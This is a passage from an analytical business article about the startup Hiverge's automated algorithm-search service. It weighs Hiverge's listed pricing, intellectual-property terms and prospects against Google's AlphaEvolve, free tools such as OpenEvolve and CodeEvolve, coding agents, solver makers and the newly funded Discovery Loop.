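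Google reduced the need for new searches in a different way with its Gemini kernel. Tuning the kernel separately for each matrix shape would have meant searching again whenever a shape changed, so the engineers looked for one rule to cover them all. The rule was tailored to Google's chips and workloads but general enough to handle new cases. Most customers will probably want a similar compromise, since the last few per cent gained from a narrower rule may not justify repeated searches.

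Hiverge offers algorithms that "continually adapt to changing environments", according to insideHPC's *Google DeepMind Alumni Launch ‘Algorithm Factory’ with $5M Seed Funding* (2025). This could mean that the algorithm adjusts itself, or that Hiverge runs a new search when conditions change. A second search should be cheaper than the first because the customer already has an evaluator and a good starting program. But someone still has to notice the change, update the test cases and check the new code.

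### What does Hiverge charge, and who owns the result?

Hiverge lists a 12-month contract on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for business software, for $1 million plus $1 for each unit of use. It has not disclosed what its customers actually pay. At that list price, the company in the worked example would spend its whole first-year saving on the contract alone. A firm with a $1 million computing bill and the same percentage gain would save only $100,000.

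The $1 million may be a placeholder, because it appears under "Custom Pricing" with an invitation to negotiate. The listing doesn't define a unit of use, so a buyer can't estimate the extra charges. Amazon may also bill separately for computing. If typical contracts are close to the listed price, Hiverge will struggle to serve the small and medium-sized companies that Fawzi described as its market in 2025. The listing had no customer reviews.

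Hiverge told Dina that customers keep control of their intellectual property. This matters to a company that wants its new algorithm to give it an advantage over competitors. The promise could cover the code a customer submits, the algorithm the Hive produces, or both. It is also unclear whether Hiverge may reuse an idea from one customer's search in another's.

The marketplace listing doesn't answer these questions. It calls confidentiality a core principle but refers buyers to the company for details of how long it keeps data and how it separates one customer's data from another's. It also says the Hive draws on "prior solutions and patterns". These may come only from earlier rounds of the same search, but a customer should ask and get the answer in the contract.

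### Google's AlphaEvolve service

Hiverge planned to use Google's cloud marketplace as one of its sales channels. In July 2026, Google opened AlphaEvolve, a competing service, to all Google Cloud customers. Selected customers had been able to use it since December 2025, according to Beyer (2026) in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*.

AlphaEvolve's customers run the evaluator on their own computers and send back the scores, so their test data can stay inside the company, which should appeal to banks and manufacturers. They still have to send Google the code they want AlphaEvolve to improve.

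Google has already named a customer in each of Hiverge's four main fields outside satellites: Oak Ridge National Laboratory in high-performance computing, FM Logistic in logistics, Klarna in finance and qBraid in quantum computing. Google has published figures for some of these customers, but Hiverge has published none for its satellite work with Airbus.

All of Google's figures come from Google or its customers, as InfoQ points out, so they call for some caution. The baselines also vary widely. Pebble, an AI company, reported a 56% smaller error in predicting how fast AI models run on GPUs, but its old method had applied the same correction factor of 0.8 to every workload. FM Logistic's 10.4% gain over a carefully optimised method may be the greater achievement. Even so, a potential buyer can learn more from these cases than from Hiverge's.

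Google's launch announcement gave no price for AlphaEvolve. In August 2026 Google added a pay-as-you-go option to Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, with no minimum and a spending limit customers can set, according to Axios' *Google targets AI sticker shock with new tools* (2026). It also planned discounts of up to 50% for work that can wait until quiet periods. It is unclear whether these terms apply to AlphaEvolve, which runs on a related platform. If they do, a customer could try a small search for far less than Hiverge's listed price, and could run a long one overnight to get the discount.

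### Free software, solvers and coding agents

A company with capable engineers can also run its own search with free software. *CVEvolve* (2026) credits Asankhaya Sharma with OpenEvolve, a free program of the same type as AlphaEvolve. Another free system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems, and beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine with the same budgets. CodeEvolve also did well with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company could therefore keep its code, data and the whole search on its own machines, which protects its secrets better than a supplier's promise to keep them confidential.

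The software is free, but companies still have to pay for computing and engineers' time. These benchmarks are much tidier than most companies' problems, and the comparison with AlphaEvolve didn't use equal budgets. Some companies will prefer to pay for help, and Hiverge isn't the only small firm that offers it. Algorithmic SuperIntelligence Labs, whose name matches the account that hosts OpenEvolve's code, says it combines a search system with expert knowledge of the customer's field.

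Makers of optimisation solvers compete by selling software that users can adapt to new conditions. If the delivery firm learns that a café needs its bread by 8 a.m., an engineer can add that condition to the problem description and rerun the solver, whereas a tailored heuristic may need a new search.

Solver makers can use algorithm search themselves. The closest published example is Kinaxis, which sells supply-chain planning software. In early tests with AlphaEvolve, Kinaxis improved important measures of forecast accuracy by more than 22% and cut running time by more than 90% on benchmark data. If such gains reach its product, many of its customers will get a better algorithm without commissioning a search, and they will gain less from a tailored one.

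The distinction between search systems and coding agents is also fading. Google has published an add-on that lets a coding agent such as Claude Code set up and run an AlphaEvolve search. Hiverge still advertises results that general-purpose language models "cannot match" and uses its CIFAR-10 record as the main proof, but Claude Fable 5 has since improved on that program. A customer with a suitable evaluator can first give an agent a few days and a fixed budget, then use the result as the baseline for Hiverge to beat.

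### Discovery Loop

Discovery Loop, a much larger company in a neighbouring field, announced its first big round on 2 December 2026, one day before Hiverge announced its own. It raised $1.2 billion, according to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026). Its chief executive, Jeff Dean, is one of Hiverge's seed investors. He left Google in August 2026 and founded Discovery Loop with his colleagues Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals.

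Its round is 30 times the size of Hiverge's, but the two companies have different aims:

| | Hiverge | Discovery Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Work so far | Improving customers' algorithms | Improving its own AI models and infrastructure |
| Longer-term aim | Tailored algorithms for many businesses | Automated research in science and engineering |
| Product | On sale | None announced |
| Latest round | $40 million | $1.2 billion |

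Discovery Loop wants AI agents to propose experiments, run thousands of them at once and learn from the results. It will start with machine learning and later work on medicines and cheaper solar energy, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*. This plan needs far more money than Hiverge's because the company must pay for large experiments long before it has anything to sell. The investors are also paying for the founders' reputations. Stanciuc cites an August report of talks that would have valued the newly founded company at about $10 billion.

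The two companies could still become competitors. Dean wrote that Discovery Loop had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and had begun sharing early results with a few companies. He also claimed that its staff were at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere, but he didn't explain how he measured this. If Discovery Loop's agents learn to improve large AI systems, they could probably improve a customer's logistics program too.

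Dean's earlier investment is still good evidence that he thought highly of Hiverge's founders in 2025. It is weaker evidence that Hiverge can beat its current rivals, since he now leads a company that may become one. It isn't public whether he invested again in December. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also invested in Discovery Loop, so it is funding a second approach to automated discovery alongside AlphaEvolve.

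### The case for and against a small specialist

Hiverge's best argument is that the search is only part of the work. InfoQ quotes a practitioner who thought most published successes depended on carefully designed test environments, although the AI got the attention. Experiments by Gideoni and colleagues support this, because restating one problem helped far more than changing the search method. Google gives customers instructions and examples, while Hiverge offers guided trials and help with the first search. Airbus may be willing to pay for experts who can turn a vague satellite problem into a precise score.

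As a specialist, Hiverge could also switch to whichever company has the best model at the time, whereas Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve users a mixture of the models on its own platform. Some customers may also prefer a supplier that doesn't compete with them, and Google competes in many markets.

But expert help is hard to expand. If each project takes two experts six months, a team of 20 can complete only 20 projects a year. Hiverge would then be closer to a consultancy than a software company, and investors usually expect a software company to grow much faster than its staff. Hiverge could avoid this by automating the work of stating problems, but its rivals are trying that too. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, for instance, describes a new interface that helps experts set up and monitor AlphaEvolve searches.

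Google has other advantages that $40 million can't buy. It owns the models, chips and cloud service, and it can test AlphaEvolve on its own systems before selling it. Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2026 that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small store of frequently used data), while earlier work had taken people months. Google could also charge little for the search and profit from the computing. If Hiverge rents models from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, it depends on suppliers that also sell its customers an alternative.

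The Hive produces readable code that a customer's engineers can maintain, so a satisfied customer may not need Hiverge again for years. Further searches on the same problem will also tend to find less. Hiverge therefore needs customers that have many different problems or whose conditions change often. Airbus, which has decided to continue with further satellite problems, is an encouraging example of the first kind.

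A small specialist seems most likely to succeed with a few large organisations whose problems are valuable to solve but hard to define. Hiverge's original plan to give smaller companies the best algorithms through a marketplace looks less promising. Those companies have smaller bills to reduce, and they can now choose between Google's service, free software and a coding agent they may already pay for.
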